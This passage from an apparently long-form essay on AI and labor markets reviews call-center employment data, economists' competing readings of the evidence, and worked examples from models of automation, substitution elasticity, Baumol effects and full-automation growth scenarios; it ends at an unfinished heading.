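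Call centers are a more direct test, because chatbots are best at answering routine questions. In October 2026, *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, put worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the company's 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight. Before ChatGPT, call centers in middle-income countries grew at about the same pace as other office work there. Since then, only the other office work has kept growing.

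Even so, 5.3% in almost three years is a modest fall for an industry many people expected to be among the first to disappear. In the Philippines, where outsourcing employs about 1.9 million people, the industry is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Outsourcing there includes more than call centers, and some of the growth may be work that richer countries have sent abroad to save money.

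### One record read three ways

In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* asked Autor, Gimbel and Anton Korinek whether AI would bring a jobs apocalypse (MIT, *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*, 2026). In their published work, the three draw different lessons from the evidence above.

Autor said in a discussion reported in MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?* that technology automates some work, complements other work and creates new work. What happens to workers depends on the balance between these effects, and his study of job titles suggests that the balance has become less favorable to them since 1980. He would have reason to worry if new kinds of work stopped appearing, or if machines did that work from the start.

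Gimbel's work at the Budget Lab measures the current state of the labor market. If AI is displacing people across the economy, the mix of occupations should show it, and so far it doesn't. This is strong evidence against the claim that the collapse has already begun. But it isn't a forecast, because almost any outcome in 2036 is compatible with a stable mix in 2026.

Korinek's model with Donghyun Suh suggests a different reading of the same history, because wages in the model can rise for a long time whether or not the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit. More years of rising wages would therefore not change Korinek's mind much, but evidence about that limit should.

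Larger groups of economists also disagree. All 16 economists on a *Wall Street Journal* panel expected AI to raise productivity, but five expected it to reduce the number of jobs, eight expected no change and two expected growth. Bharat Chandar, who worked on the payroll study and reports these results in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, was among the five, although he does not expect a "jobs bloodbath".

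### Slow adoption and painful moves

History is a much better guide to how fast technology spreads. The automatic telephone exchange was patented in 1891, but the Bell System, which ran most American telephones, did not open its first one until 1919 and kept some operators connecting calls by hand until 1978. In a 2010 study of 15 technologies, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention.

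Radiology is a recent case. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do the job better within five or perhaps ten years. Chicago Booth Review reports that, ten years later, American hospitals can choose from more than 500 approved AI imaging products and still can't find enough radiologists.

AI may spread faster than earlier technologies. Chicago Booth Review reports that people adopted generative AI more quickly than the personal computer or the internet. Much of the usual delay comes from human work, such as redesigning offices, training staff and writing software to connect new systems to old ones. Machines that could do every task could do this work too, though managers, customers and regulators would still have to let them. So past delays are good evidence about the next few years but weaker evidence about what happens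 after full automation.

People whose jobs disappear often don't get the good new ones. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson describe how the earnings of English hand-loom weavers fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820. Many stayed in the trade for decades afterwards, at wages that factory workers would have refused.

James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied what happened after American cities switched to automatic telephone exchanges between 1920 and 1940. Operating a switchboard had been one of the most common jobs for young women. Those who came of age after the switch were about as likely to have work as those before them, because offices and restaurants hired them instead. But women who were already operators when their city switched were less likely to be working ten years later, and those who were working had often moved to lower-paid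 occupations.

Call center workers are now making similar moves. Better-paid office work is still growing in the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied. But only 10.8% of workers there who leave call centers for another kind of job move into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rises by 7% to 13%. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

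## How machines have raised the value of human work

Machines now do most of the digging, weaving and arithmetic that people did in 1800, yet workers in rich countries earn many times what workers earned then. Economists explain this mainly by complementarity. A machine that does part of a job makes the person who does the rest more productive, as an excavator does for its driver, and employers then compete for that person's time, which raises wages. This explanation includes a mechanism, which the historical record alone does not, so we can ask when that mechanism would stop working.

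### One baker and ten ovens

The production function from the first chapter shows how strong the effect can be. If K machines and L workers have equal weight, it becomes

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

An elasticity of 0.5 makes ρ equal to −1, and the formula simplifies to Y = 2KL/(K + L).

With one oven, one baker produces 1 unit of bread. The wage is 2K²/(K + L)², where K is the number of ovens and L the number of bakers, so the baker earns 0.50, or half of the bread. With ten ovens, the baker produces 1.82 units and earns 1.65, or 91% of the total, because ovens are now plentiful and the baker's time is scarce. A second baker would add 1.5 units of bread, while an eleventh oven would add less than 0.02. All ten ovens together earn 0.17, about a third of what the single oven earned.

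If machines that bake without any help replace the ovens, output becomes K + L. One machine and one baker produce 2 units and earn 1 each. Ten machines and one baker produce 11 units, but the baker still earns 1, because another baker would add only 1. The labor share falls from 50% to 9%.

| Elasticity | Wage with one machine | Wage with ten machines | Labor share with one machine | Labor share with ten machines |
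|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.65 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.58 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.04 | 50% | 24% |
| Infinite (Y = K + L) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 9% |

Adding machines does not lower the wage, however easily machines can substitute for workers, as long as the two are the only inputs and the formula relating them to output stays the same.

### Half a century of estimates

Economists estimate the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers by measuring how much the ratio of machines to workers changes when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, gathered 3,186 such estimates from 121 studies. With each study weighted equally, the average was 0.9, which is close to one. Most central-bank models assume a value of one, largely because it keeps the mathematics simple.

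Gechert and colleagues argue that the average is too high. Noisy data should produce estimates that are too low about as often as too high. But researchers prefer to publish positive and statistically significant results, and with noisy data only a large estimate is significant. The noisier studies do report larger elasticities, and correcting for this lowers the average to 0.5. Gechert and colleagues then give more weight to studies that compare industries rather than countries, and to studies that account for firms' demand for capital as well as labor. This lowers the average to 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval that reaches 0.6. They concede that the choice of best methods is subjective, but all three averages are below one, which suggests that the machines of the past mostly made workers more valuable.

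Such a low elasticity makes the falling labor share harder to explain. At 0.3, going from one oven to ten would raise the baker's share to over 99%. Technology has also made workers more productive, which partly explains the gap because it has the same effect in the formula as adding workers. But Gechert and colleagues point out that cheaper or more plentiful machines can explain a falling share only if the elasticity is above one. Economists have therefore looked for explanations that work with a low elasticity, such as offshoring, the growing weight of a few large firms, and automation itself.

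Estimates from partly automated economies may not carry over to full automation. For example, a restaurant facing higher wages in 1990 could buy a better dishwasher but not a robot that waits tables, so it kept its waiters. An economist studying it would have found a low elasticity. If such a robot had been on sale, the restaurant might have replaced all its waiters after a small wage rise. Trammell and Korinek consider a low elasticity a sensible starting point, but note that it may change over time for reasons unrelated to the number of machines and workers. The estimates are a good guide to wages only if AI resembles earlier machines.

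### When machines take over tasks

More or better ovens make a baker more valuable, but a machine that shapes the loaves takes over part of the baker's work. *The Race Between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2017; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2018) presents what is probably the best-known model of this difference.

In Korinek and Suh's model, people can do every task, but machines can do only those below a threshold of complexity. Automation raises the threshold, which affects wages in two ways. The displacement effect lowers them, because the same number of workers must share fewer tasks, and each extra worker on a task adds less. The productivity effect raises them, because cheaper production increases output and with it the demand for labor in the remaining tasks.

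A simplified example shows how the two effects compare. Suppose that each task receives an equal share of spending, and that workers and machines are equally good at the tasks both can do. One hundred workers do half of the tasks and 400 machines do the other half. Output is 400 units, so each worker earns 2 and each machine earns 0.5. Then machines become able to do another tenth of all the tasks. Output rises to about 450, but workers now receive only 40% of it, and the wage falls to 1.80.

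If there had been 10,000 machines, each would have cost only a hundredth as much as a worker, and the same step would have raised the wage from 10 to 12.4. In this example, wages rise immediately only if a worker costs more than about 11 times as much as a machine. A machine that is barely cheaper than the worker it replaces, such as an automated telephone menu that replaces a receptionist, is therefore a greater threat to workers than one that is much cheaper. Acemoglu and Restrepo draw the same conclusion from the full model.

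The fall in wages need not last. The return on machines rises when they take over new tasks, so people build more of them. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that this continues until the return falls back to its original level. In the example with 400 machines, the stock grows to about 850, output reaches 707, and the wage climbs from 1.80 to 2.83, above the original 2. Workers still receive 40% of output, down from half.

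The model also helps explain why estimated elasticities are low. If firms already use machines for every task machines can do, higher wages cannot lead them to automate more tasks. If machines could do more tasks but are too expensive for some of them, higher wages lead firms to automate those tasks, and the elasticity is higher. So the low estimates may partly reflect what past machines could not do.

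### New tasks for people

Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the long stability of labor's share of income to new tasks. Automation alone would keep reducing that share as machines took over one task after another. In their model, inventors also create more complex tasks that replace the simplest ones and that people do more productively. These new tasks raise wages, employment and the labor share.

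As evidence, they report that American occupations with more new job titles in 1980 grew faster over the next 35 years. They associate about 60% of the roughly 50 million jobs added in that period with this faster growth. In 2000, about 70% of software developers had new job titles. The link between new titles and job growth is a correlation, and occupations growing for other reasons may have acquired new titles, but it fits the census evidence that Autor and colleagues later collected.

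In the model, changes in the cost of labor keep the two kinds of invention in balance. When automation makes labor cheaper, automating the next task saves less money and inventing a task for people becomes more profitable. Some inventors therefore switch from automation to new tasks, and the labor share recovers. If automation has become permanently easier to invent, the economy still stabilizes, but with lower employment and a lower labor share.

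This balance depends on an assumption about patents. In the main version of the model, inventors must compensate the owners of the technology they replace. Acemoglu and Restrepo also consider the more usual assumption that inventors owe those owners nothing. The balance is then stable only if automation becomes harder as it approaches the most complex tasks. Otherwise, the economy moves toward machines doing either everything or nothing.

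New tasks also don't benefit every worker at first. Occupations with more new job titles have employed people with more schooling, so new tasks widen the pay gap between them and workers with less schooling. In an extension of the model, workers with less schooling catch up if the new work eventually becomes routine enough for them to do equally well. If it never does, the gap grows without limit.

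### People are better at new tasks by assumption

Acemoglu and Restrepo assume, rather than derive from their model, that people are more productive at newer, more complex tasks, while machines are equally productive at every task they can do. They use this assumption to answer Leontief's comparison of workers with horses, arguing that "humans have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks" and that horses did not.

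The assumption that people do new jobs first suits machines that engineers have to design for a particular job. When hospitals first needed radiology technicians, nobody could have built a machine to do the work, because nobody yet knew exactly what it involved. People learned the job, and engineers could start automating parts of it later. With AGI there would be no such delay, because it could start a new job on the same day as a person.

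People sometimes cite the paper as if it showed that new tasks will always rescue labor. But one of the possible long-run outcomes in the paper is that machines do every task and the labor share is zero, which Acemoglu and Restrepo compare to Leontief's "horse equilibrium". Machines must be able to do even the newest tasks, and they must be cheap relative to workers. In the version where the pace of invention is given, machines are cheap enough if

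ρ + δ + θg < B.

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future (no longer the parameter in the production function), δ is the rate at which machines wear out, and θg is the extra return that savers want when incomes are growing. B is what machines produce each year, as a fraction of their value, when they do all the work. If the three terms on the left are 3%, 5% and 2%, full automation is possible once machines produce more than 10% of their value a year.

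In the simplest version of their model, Acemoglu and Restrepo exclude economies with so much capital that firms would not use new tasks, "which we view as the less interesting case". That was reasonable for a paper about the past two centuries. They also warn that a large enough improvement in machines could move the economy into full automation, "with disastrous consequences for labor".

The example with 100 workers shows how sudden the change could be. Suppose automation continues and people build machines until each machine again earns 0.5. When machines do 90% of the tasks, the wage is 512, because the few tasks left to people limit total output. This would take over 2,000 times as many machines as at the start. When machines can also do the last 10%, output is the number of machines plus the number of workers, as with the machines that bake without help. The wage then drops to 1, half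 its starting level.

### When average wages must rise

Economists have a more general argument that new technology raises wages, and it doesn't require people to be better at new tasks. *Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019) shows that new technology is unlikely to lower wages for all workers, and that it raises the average wage if machines and other investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods. Herbert Simon published a simpler version in 1965, according to Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019).

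Simon's economy produces one good, which people can consume or use as capital. Suppose the good is grain, and that growing 100 sacks takes 50 days of work and uses up 50 sacks of capital. At 10% interest, the capital costs 55 sacks. The other 45 pay for the work, so the wage is 0.9 sacks a day. Somebody then invents a method that takes only 10 days of work but uses up 80 sacks of capital. At the old wage, 100 sacks now cost 97 to grow. Farmers adopt the method and compete for workers until the profit is gone. The capital now costs 88 sacks, which leaves 12 for 10 days of work, so the wage rises to 1.2 sacks a day.

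The method saves labor, yet workers receive the whole gain. Owners of capital can't keep any of it because anybody can save grain and lend it, and this competition holds interest at 10%. Nobody can produce more workers in the same way, so the extra output goes to existing workers.

The working-paper version of Caselli and Manning (2017) extends this to an economy with many goods and many kinds of workers. It assumes constant returns to scale, perfect competition and a constant interest rate. Under these assumptions, any improvement in technology must benefit at least one kind of worker, whatever happens to the price of investment goods. If people can move freely between occupations, all workers gain, because wages in different occupations then rise and fall together. Without free movement, the average wage can rise while most workers lose, and some kinds of work may no longer pay anything.

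The price condition has mostly held, since investment goods have become cheaper relative to consumer goods. The assumption of a constant interest rate is more doubtful. The new way of growing grain uses eight times as much capital for each day of work. If savings don't keep up and interest rises to 14%, the capital costs 91.2 sacks and the wage falls to 0.88, which is lower than before the invention. In a comment on the Digitopoly post, the economist Ben Moll said that he, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo had overturned the result by making capital harder to supply.

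Allen also attributes the slow growth of British wages before 1840 to scarce savings. Caselli and Manning compare an economy before and after it has fully adjusted but leave out the transition, so their result is consistent with workers waiting decades for the gains, as English mill workers may have done.

The result can also fail if new technology gives firms more power to raise prices, or if something other than labor is scarce. If robots needed a rare earth, for example, the gains might go to the owners of the mines. Caselli and Manning think this is possible but point out that most people who worry about robots have something else in mind.

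Full automation removes the basis of the argument. Caselli and Manning acknowledge that if factories could produce robots identical to people, labor would in effect no longer be in fixed supply. They say that wages would then fall to zero, but so would prices, in an economy of "total abundance", so it is unclear how much a worker could buy. They also say that their method is not well suited to this case. The proof is convincing for technologies that leave human labor scarce, as every technology so far has.

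### A forecast of less than 1%

Acemoglu applied the task approach to AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025, first circulated in 2024). He estimated how much AI would add over ten years to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital.

He based the calculation on a version of Hulten's theorem. The productivity gain equals the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, weighted by their value, multiplied by the average saving on those tasks. Similarly, a family that spends 4.6% of its budget on electricity saves about 0.6% of its budget if electricity becomes 14% cheaper.

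*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay, traces Acemoglu's figure of 4.6% of all tasks to two studies. One found that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and the other that using it would be profitable within ten years for about 23% of those. In Fortune's *MIT economist markets overestimated AI driven productivity gains* (2024), Acemoglu combines the 4.6% with an average saving of about 14%, taken from studies of businesses that use generative AI, and arrives at a gain of 0.66% over the whole decade. An earlier draft put the gain at 0.71%. It also gave a figure below 0.55%, because the first studies looked at tasks AI can learn easily, while many others depend on context and have no clear measure of success. Acemoglu's example of a harder task is medical diagnosis, which he thinks needs much more reliable models.

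Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) called a gain of about 0.7 percentage points plausible for a single year, ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Hulten's theorem gives roughly that figure if AI affects 25% of tasks by value and saves 28% on each. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.25 to 0.6 points from Filippucci, Gal and Schief, and one of 0.5 to 1.3 points a year from Aghion and Bunel, who relied on estimates of the tasks GPT-4 could do with the help of other software. Most of the difference comes from the numbers being multiplied, since the multiplication itself is not in dispute.

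Critics object that Acemoglu fixes these numbers in advance. The 20% comes from a 2023 study of the AI of that time and its likely extensions, and AI can do far more now. The calculation also leaves out ways AI could have larger effects, such as speeding up scientific research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that the paper's biggest problem is claiming to cover AI's whole economic impact while excluding the most important channels.

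A defender of Acemoglu's estimate can reply that a ten-year forecast should start from what AI can do now or will clearly be able to do soon. Firms take years to reorganize around a new technology, so a task that AI first masters in the eighth year will add little to output by the tenth. A forecaster who includes abilities that nobody has demonstrated is mostly guessing, and can get any answer by assuming enough. Readers can also easily see which number in Acemoglu's estimate to change when the evidence changes.

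This defends the method well, but the 4.6% estimate less well. It relies on AI's abilities growing slowly relative to the time firms need to adopt them, and AI has improved quickly enough since 2023 to make 4.6% look too low. The 14% figure has the same weakness, because it describes workers using early tools, not AI doing whole tasks on its own.

Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes, so the calculation could not forecast the effects of full automation even with larger inputs. If machines cut the cost of every task by 80%, the calculation gives a gain of 80%. But an economy that needs only a fifth of its resources to make what it made before can make five times as much, a gain of 400%.

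## Baumol effects and the tasks left to people

When machines make some tasks much cheaper, people spend a growing share of their income on the tasks that stay expensive. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, and it is one of their main reasons for expecting human work to keep its value. Even if machines do nearly everything else, most spending may go to the few tasks that still need people.

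The usual illustration of the Baumol effect is a string quartet. Popik, in *Baumol's Disease*, credits it to Baumol and William Bowen, who pointed out that a Beethoven quartet needs the same number of players today as in the 1800s. Baumol, in *Unbalanced Growth* (1967), used a half-hour horn quintet, which takes two and a half person-hours to perform. He wrote that any attempt to raise productivity there "is likely to be viewed with concern by critics and audience alike".

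Musicians earn far more than they did in the 1800s because orchestras compete with factories and offices for workers. Suppose car workers learn to make four times as many cars an hour, and wages everywhere rise fourfold. The labor in a car costs the same as before, but the labor in a concert costs four times as much because a concert still takes as many hours of work. In farming, where productivity has grown quickly, output has risen while the sector's share of spending has shrunk.

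### Two tasks and one machine

Suppose a hospital needs laboratory work and nursing in equal measure, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. At first people do both, and a day's worth of either costs $200. Then a machine takes over the laboratory work and does a day's worth for $2.

Laboratory work is now 100 times cheaper relative to nursing. With an elasticity of 0.5, the hospital uses ten times as much laboratory work for each day of nursing, since 100^0.5 = 10. For every $200 it spends on nursing, it spends 10 × $2 = $20 on laboratory work. Nursing has therefore risen from 50% of spending to 91%, while the automated task has fallen to 9%.

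Nurses can also buy more with their pay. If a treatment originally takes a day of laboratory work and a day of nursing, at $200 each, it costs $400, and a nurse's daily wage buys half a treatment. Once a day's worth of laboratory work costs $2, a treatment uses 5.5 days' worth of it and 0.55 days of nursing. The treatment then costs $121, so the same wage buys 1.65 treatments.

Suppose a machine can also do the nursing for $2 a day. Spending returns to half on each task, but machines get all of it unless a nurse will work for $2 a day. A treatment now costs $4, so a nurse's $2 daily wage buys half of one, as it did at the start. The nurses lose both their 91% share of spending and their rise in pay, although the elasticity between the tasks is still 0.5. The Baumol effect moves spending toward whatever is hard to produce more of, so it helps workers only while some of that work still requires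 people.

### Two-thirds of income for a vanishing share of tasks

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, extended this to an economy with many tasks, where machines take over more of them every year. If β is the fraction of tasks that machines do, output is

Y = A[β^(1−ρ)K^ρ + (1−β)^(1−ρ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here ρ is negative, so the elasticity between tasks is below one. The formula implies that capital and labor divide income in the ratio

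capital share / labor share = (β/(1−β))^(1−ρ) × (K/L)^ρ.

The first factor grows as machines take over more tasks, while the second shrinks as machines become more plentiful, because ρ is negative and machine-made output gets cheaper. The labor share depends on which factor changes faster.

With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1. When machines do 90% of tasks, workers keep two-thirds of income if there are 162 machines per worker. At 99%, keeping that share requires about 19,600 machines per worker. In one simulation, Aghion and colleagues let machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The automated fraction approaches 100% but never reaches it, output grows steadily, and labor still ends up with around two-thirds of income. A stable labor share therefore doesn't show that automation is slow or far from complete.

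Workers keep their two-thirds share of income only if people build machines fast enough. If automation jumped from 90% to 99% of tasks while the number of machines per worker stayed at 162, the labor share would fall below 2%. Aghion and colleagues note that very fast automation can drive the labor share to zero even if some tasks always need people. The steady growth in their simulation also requires machines to spread to new tasks without getting better at old ones, which they concede is too extreme.

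In the model, two-thirds of income can go to workers even if they do only 1% or 0.01% of the tasks. But when β, the share of tasks automated, reaches one, labor drops out of the formula, output becomes AK, and people earn nothing from work.

### Weak links and unlimited software

A weak link is a task that limits total output no matter how much of the other tasks gets done. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this idea in 1993, calling it the O-ring theory after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. If a product needs ten steps and each goes right 90% of the time, only 35% of the products work. Perfecting nine of the steps raises this to 90%, and only improving the tenth can raise it further.

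*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applied the idea to software, which accounts for about 2% of American GDP. With unlimited software, Americans would be "just 2% richer". They would still need houses, food and medical care, and more software would do little to provide them.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) give the formula behind this figure in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* If tasks that make up a share s of spending become free and unlimited, output is multiplied by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is one, so if s is 0.02, output is multiplied by 1/0.98, or about 1.02. They also consider unlimited cognitive work, which they treat as half of all paid work and so a third of GDP.

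| Elasticity between tasks | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The right-hand column depends heavily on the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, partly because estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor are low, and the elasticity between tasks should be lower still. They also cite the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers, which fell from about 4.3% to 3.0% between the late 1990s and today, although computing capacity grew enormously. As with the hospital's laboratory work, the price of computing fell faster than its use rose.

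This is good evidence that computing and other tasks are complements. But the 2% figure covers only the tasks software does now. An accountant's salary is not part of software spending, and if software becomes able to do the accountant's job, the share s in the formula rises. The 2% estimate is therefore right for better and cheaper versions of today's software but far too low for software that replaces office workers.

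Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, adds that land, natural resources and slow-moving organizations can also be weak links. These would limit growth even if machines did all the work, but the income from scarce land goes to landowners rather than workers.

### How much past growth came from automation

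Jones and Tonetti used the same framework to measure how machines have contributed to American growth since 1950. In their model, a firm gains nothing when it first switches a task to machines, because machines and people cost the same at that point. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving at the task while people barely improve.

Government statistics cover output, capital, labor and incomes, but not which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list at least a hundred essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks people still did.

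The economy-wide effectiveness of labor grew by 2.3% a year. As people moved into fewer tasks, more of them worked on each, which alone would have raised labor's effectiveness by 1.7%/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4%, a year. This implies that people did not get better at particular tasks. Jones and Tonetti find this believable because a graduate without a computer probably writes essays or inverts matrices about as well as one could in 1950.

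Machines account for the rest. For total factor productivity to grow 1.2% a year, machines must have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. In the computer industry, the gap was at least 9.5 points. If firms had been unable to automate anything new after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened, even with machines improving as fast as they did. Better machines would have kept making the same tasks cheaper, and those tasks would have mattered less and less to growth.

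The measure of automation is the weakest part of this calculation. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the gap shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. The estimated gap also changed from 5 points or more, in the abstract in Marginal Revolution's February blog post *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), to at least 3 in the late March version. The claim that growth came from using machines for more tasks is plausible, but the 87% figure is rough.

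### A schedule with three endings

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Part of output pays for research, research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They arrange tasks from the easiest for machines, i = 0, to the hardest, i = 1, and assume that the productivity of machines relative to people at each task is proportional to

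f(i) = (1−i)^μ / (1 + μ₀(1−i)^μ) + f̄.

The function falls as tasks get harder. As ideas accumulate, machines become more productive at every task, and firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than workers. Jones and Tonetti choose μ and μ₀ to match the automation and income shares of 1950 to 2023. But f̄, which determines what happens to the last tasks, can't be estimated from data on an economy where people still do many tasks, so they try three scenarios.

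| Ending | Labor share in the long run | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over every task | Zero | Explodes |
| Human tasks dwindle but never run out | About 64% | Rises toward 19% a year if past patterns continue |
| 3% of tasks stay human forever | 100% | Falls to about 0.5% a year |

In the bottom row, machines do 97% of the work at almost no cost, and people earn the whole national income for doing the other 3%. Growth slows to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year by introspection. In the top row, people earn a negligible share of national income.

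How soon the three outcomes diverge depends on how fast machines improve. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. The outcomes look the same for about 75 years, with rising output and plenty of human work, so people living then could not tell from the growth figures which one was coming.

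In the faster case, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must still do some tasks. A real economy would run short of energy or materials before that happened. The simulation also starts too fast, with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate.

Even the slow case is close to explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback loop with a number Φ, and growth explodes if Φ is above one. In the middle ending, Φ is 0.95 in the slow case and 2.06 in the fast one. If population grows 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 eventually gives growth of 0.95 × 1% / (1 − 0.95), or 19% a year, though the economy takes centuries to approach that rate. Small changes to the inputs would push Φ above one.

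By May, the fast case in Jones's talk showed growth of 13% in 2040, up from just under 10% in the March paper. In both versions, growth speeds up gradually because machines have to take over nearly all the weak links before the feedback loop dominates.

In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia derive the pace of automation from the accumulation of data instead of assuming it. When their economy eventually automates everything, the last human tasks also disappear slowly. Yet growth explodes and wages stagnate in the long run, so the slow disappearance of human tasks does not guarantee rising pay.

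### Criticism of the slow path

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) accepts Jones and Tonetti's analysis of the past but doubts that their model can describe AI. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, whereas real firms would direct research at the bottlenecks, because the Baumol effect makes automating them more valuable. Once nursing takes 91% of the hospital's budget, a nursing robot is worth far more than a better laboratory machine.

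Coey also points out that the model's single stock of ideas cannot represent AI that improves itself faster than it improves anything else. The model also has no digital workers, which firms could produce in quantity and assign to tasks that would otherwise need people. Coey suggests adding them as a third input alongside capital and labor. This would weaken the main limit on growth, the slow improvement of human workers.

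Coey also complains that Jones and Tonetti fit the model to more than 40 years of data, when the most important information about AI comes from the last few. Their fast case partly addresses this by treating AI as a break with the past. But that case is based on the history of the computer industry, which AI may not follow either. Coey acknowledges that suggesting extensions is much easier than building models that include them.

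The economist Tom Cunningham, formerly of OpenAI, makes a simpler objection in *Taking AGI Literally*. He counts physical tasks done through robots as part of AGI, so if output still depends on something only people can do, AGI has not arrived. On this view, economists who predict modest growth because of weak links are in effect predicting that AGI is decades away, and Cunningham asks why they are so confident.

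Cunningham's logic is right, and Jones and Tonetti's model is consistent with it. In the version where machines eventually take over every task, growth explodes and the labor share falls to zero. Jones told an audience in May that growth could explode, "but slowly!" Weak links are therefore a reason to expect full automation to come late, but they don't show that workers would do well after it.

Jones and Tonetti argue for a late date because the last tasks in their data take longest to automate. They expect people to keep comforting patients with dementia at night, rewiring old buildings and running kindergartens for at least several decades. Jones's example of slow progress is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after the American defense research agency DARPA held its 2005 robot-car race.

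Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about Jones's work, argues for an earlier date. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that learns across many kinds of tasks. The post predicts robots with the general abilities of a typical worker around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Weak links such as energy would remain, but few would be human, so the elasticity between tasks would stop mattering for workers.

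Since 2023, AI has improved at office work much faster than the historical record would suggest, which counts against the slow case. But most of Jones and Tonetti's examples of lasting human work require physical work, trust or both, and progress at cognitive tasks is weaker evidence about those. Robots that could care for dementia patients on a night shift would do more to settle this disagreement than another improvement in coding.

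Workers in a particular job may lose pay before the last weak link in the economy is automated. Jones argues that automating three-quarters of a job can raise pay for the remaining tasks, as seems to have happened with radiologists, but that automating all of it lowers pay, as self-driving cars could do to Uber drivers. Displaced drivers would then compete for the work people still do, which would hold down pay even where the Baumol effect was pushing it up.

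### When buyers want a person

Some tasks might stay human because buyers want a person to do them. A machine may reproduce the sound of a horn quintet perfectly, but machines can never do every task if "a concert given by people" counts as one. They can do the job if the task is only to fill a hall with music, and musicians' jobs then depend on what audiences prefer.

The economist Alex Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas defined it as goods and services that are worth more partly because a human was involved. *What will be scarce?* includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and the arts, and says these sectors together employ nearly 50 million Americans. Starbucks, one of the examples, could have automated its cafes years ago and moved in that direction, but then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas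 per store.

Imas expects the relational sector to grow because people buy different things as they get richer. In a 2021 study, Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri attributed over 75% of past shifts between farming, manufacturing and services to rising incomes, and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much higher for dining out, entertainment and education.

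Experiments suggest why this demand might be hard to satisfy. Imas and Kristóf Madarász found that people would pay about twice as much for an item after learning that a random group of others could not have it. The buyers were anonymous, so they were not showing off. With Graelin Mandel, Imas then asked people to bid for art prints and varied how much AI had supposedly contributed. Offering a print as a single copy instead of one of many raised the value of human-made art by 44%, but of AI-made art by only 21%. Imas concludes that AI makes an object feel reproducible even when it is the only one.

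The art experiment shows that buyers care about where a picture came from, though AI-made art kept nearly half of the premium. The experiment doesn't show how many patients would pay for a human nurse if a robot were better and cost a hundredth as much. People also buy art partly for its rarity, but they don't choose dental care for that reason.

Philip Trammell, who co-wrote the survey of growth models that the first chapter draws on, shows how even a mild preference for human work could dominate the economy. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), a consumer's satisfaction is

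u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human-made ones. Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and people at most 1. Prices follow the satisfaction from one more unit of each. If L stays at 1, the formula implies that labor's share of spending is 9% when K is 1, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10. By then people have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing.

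### New things to buy

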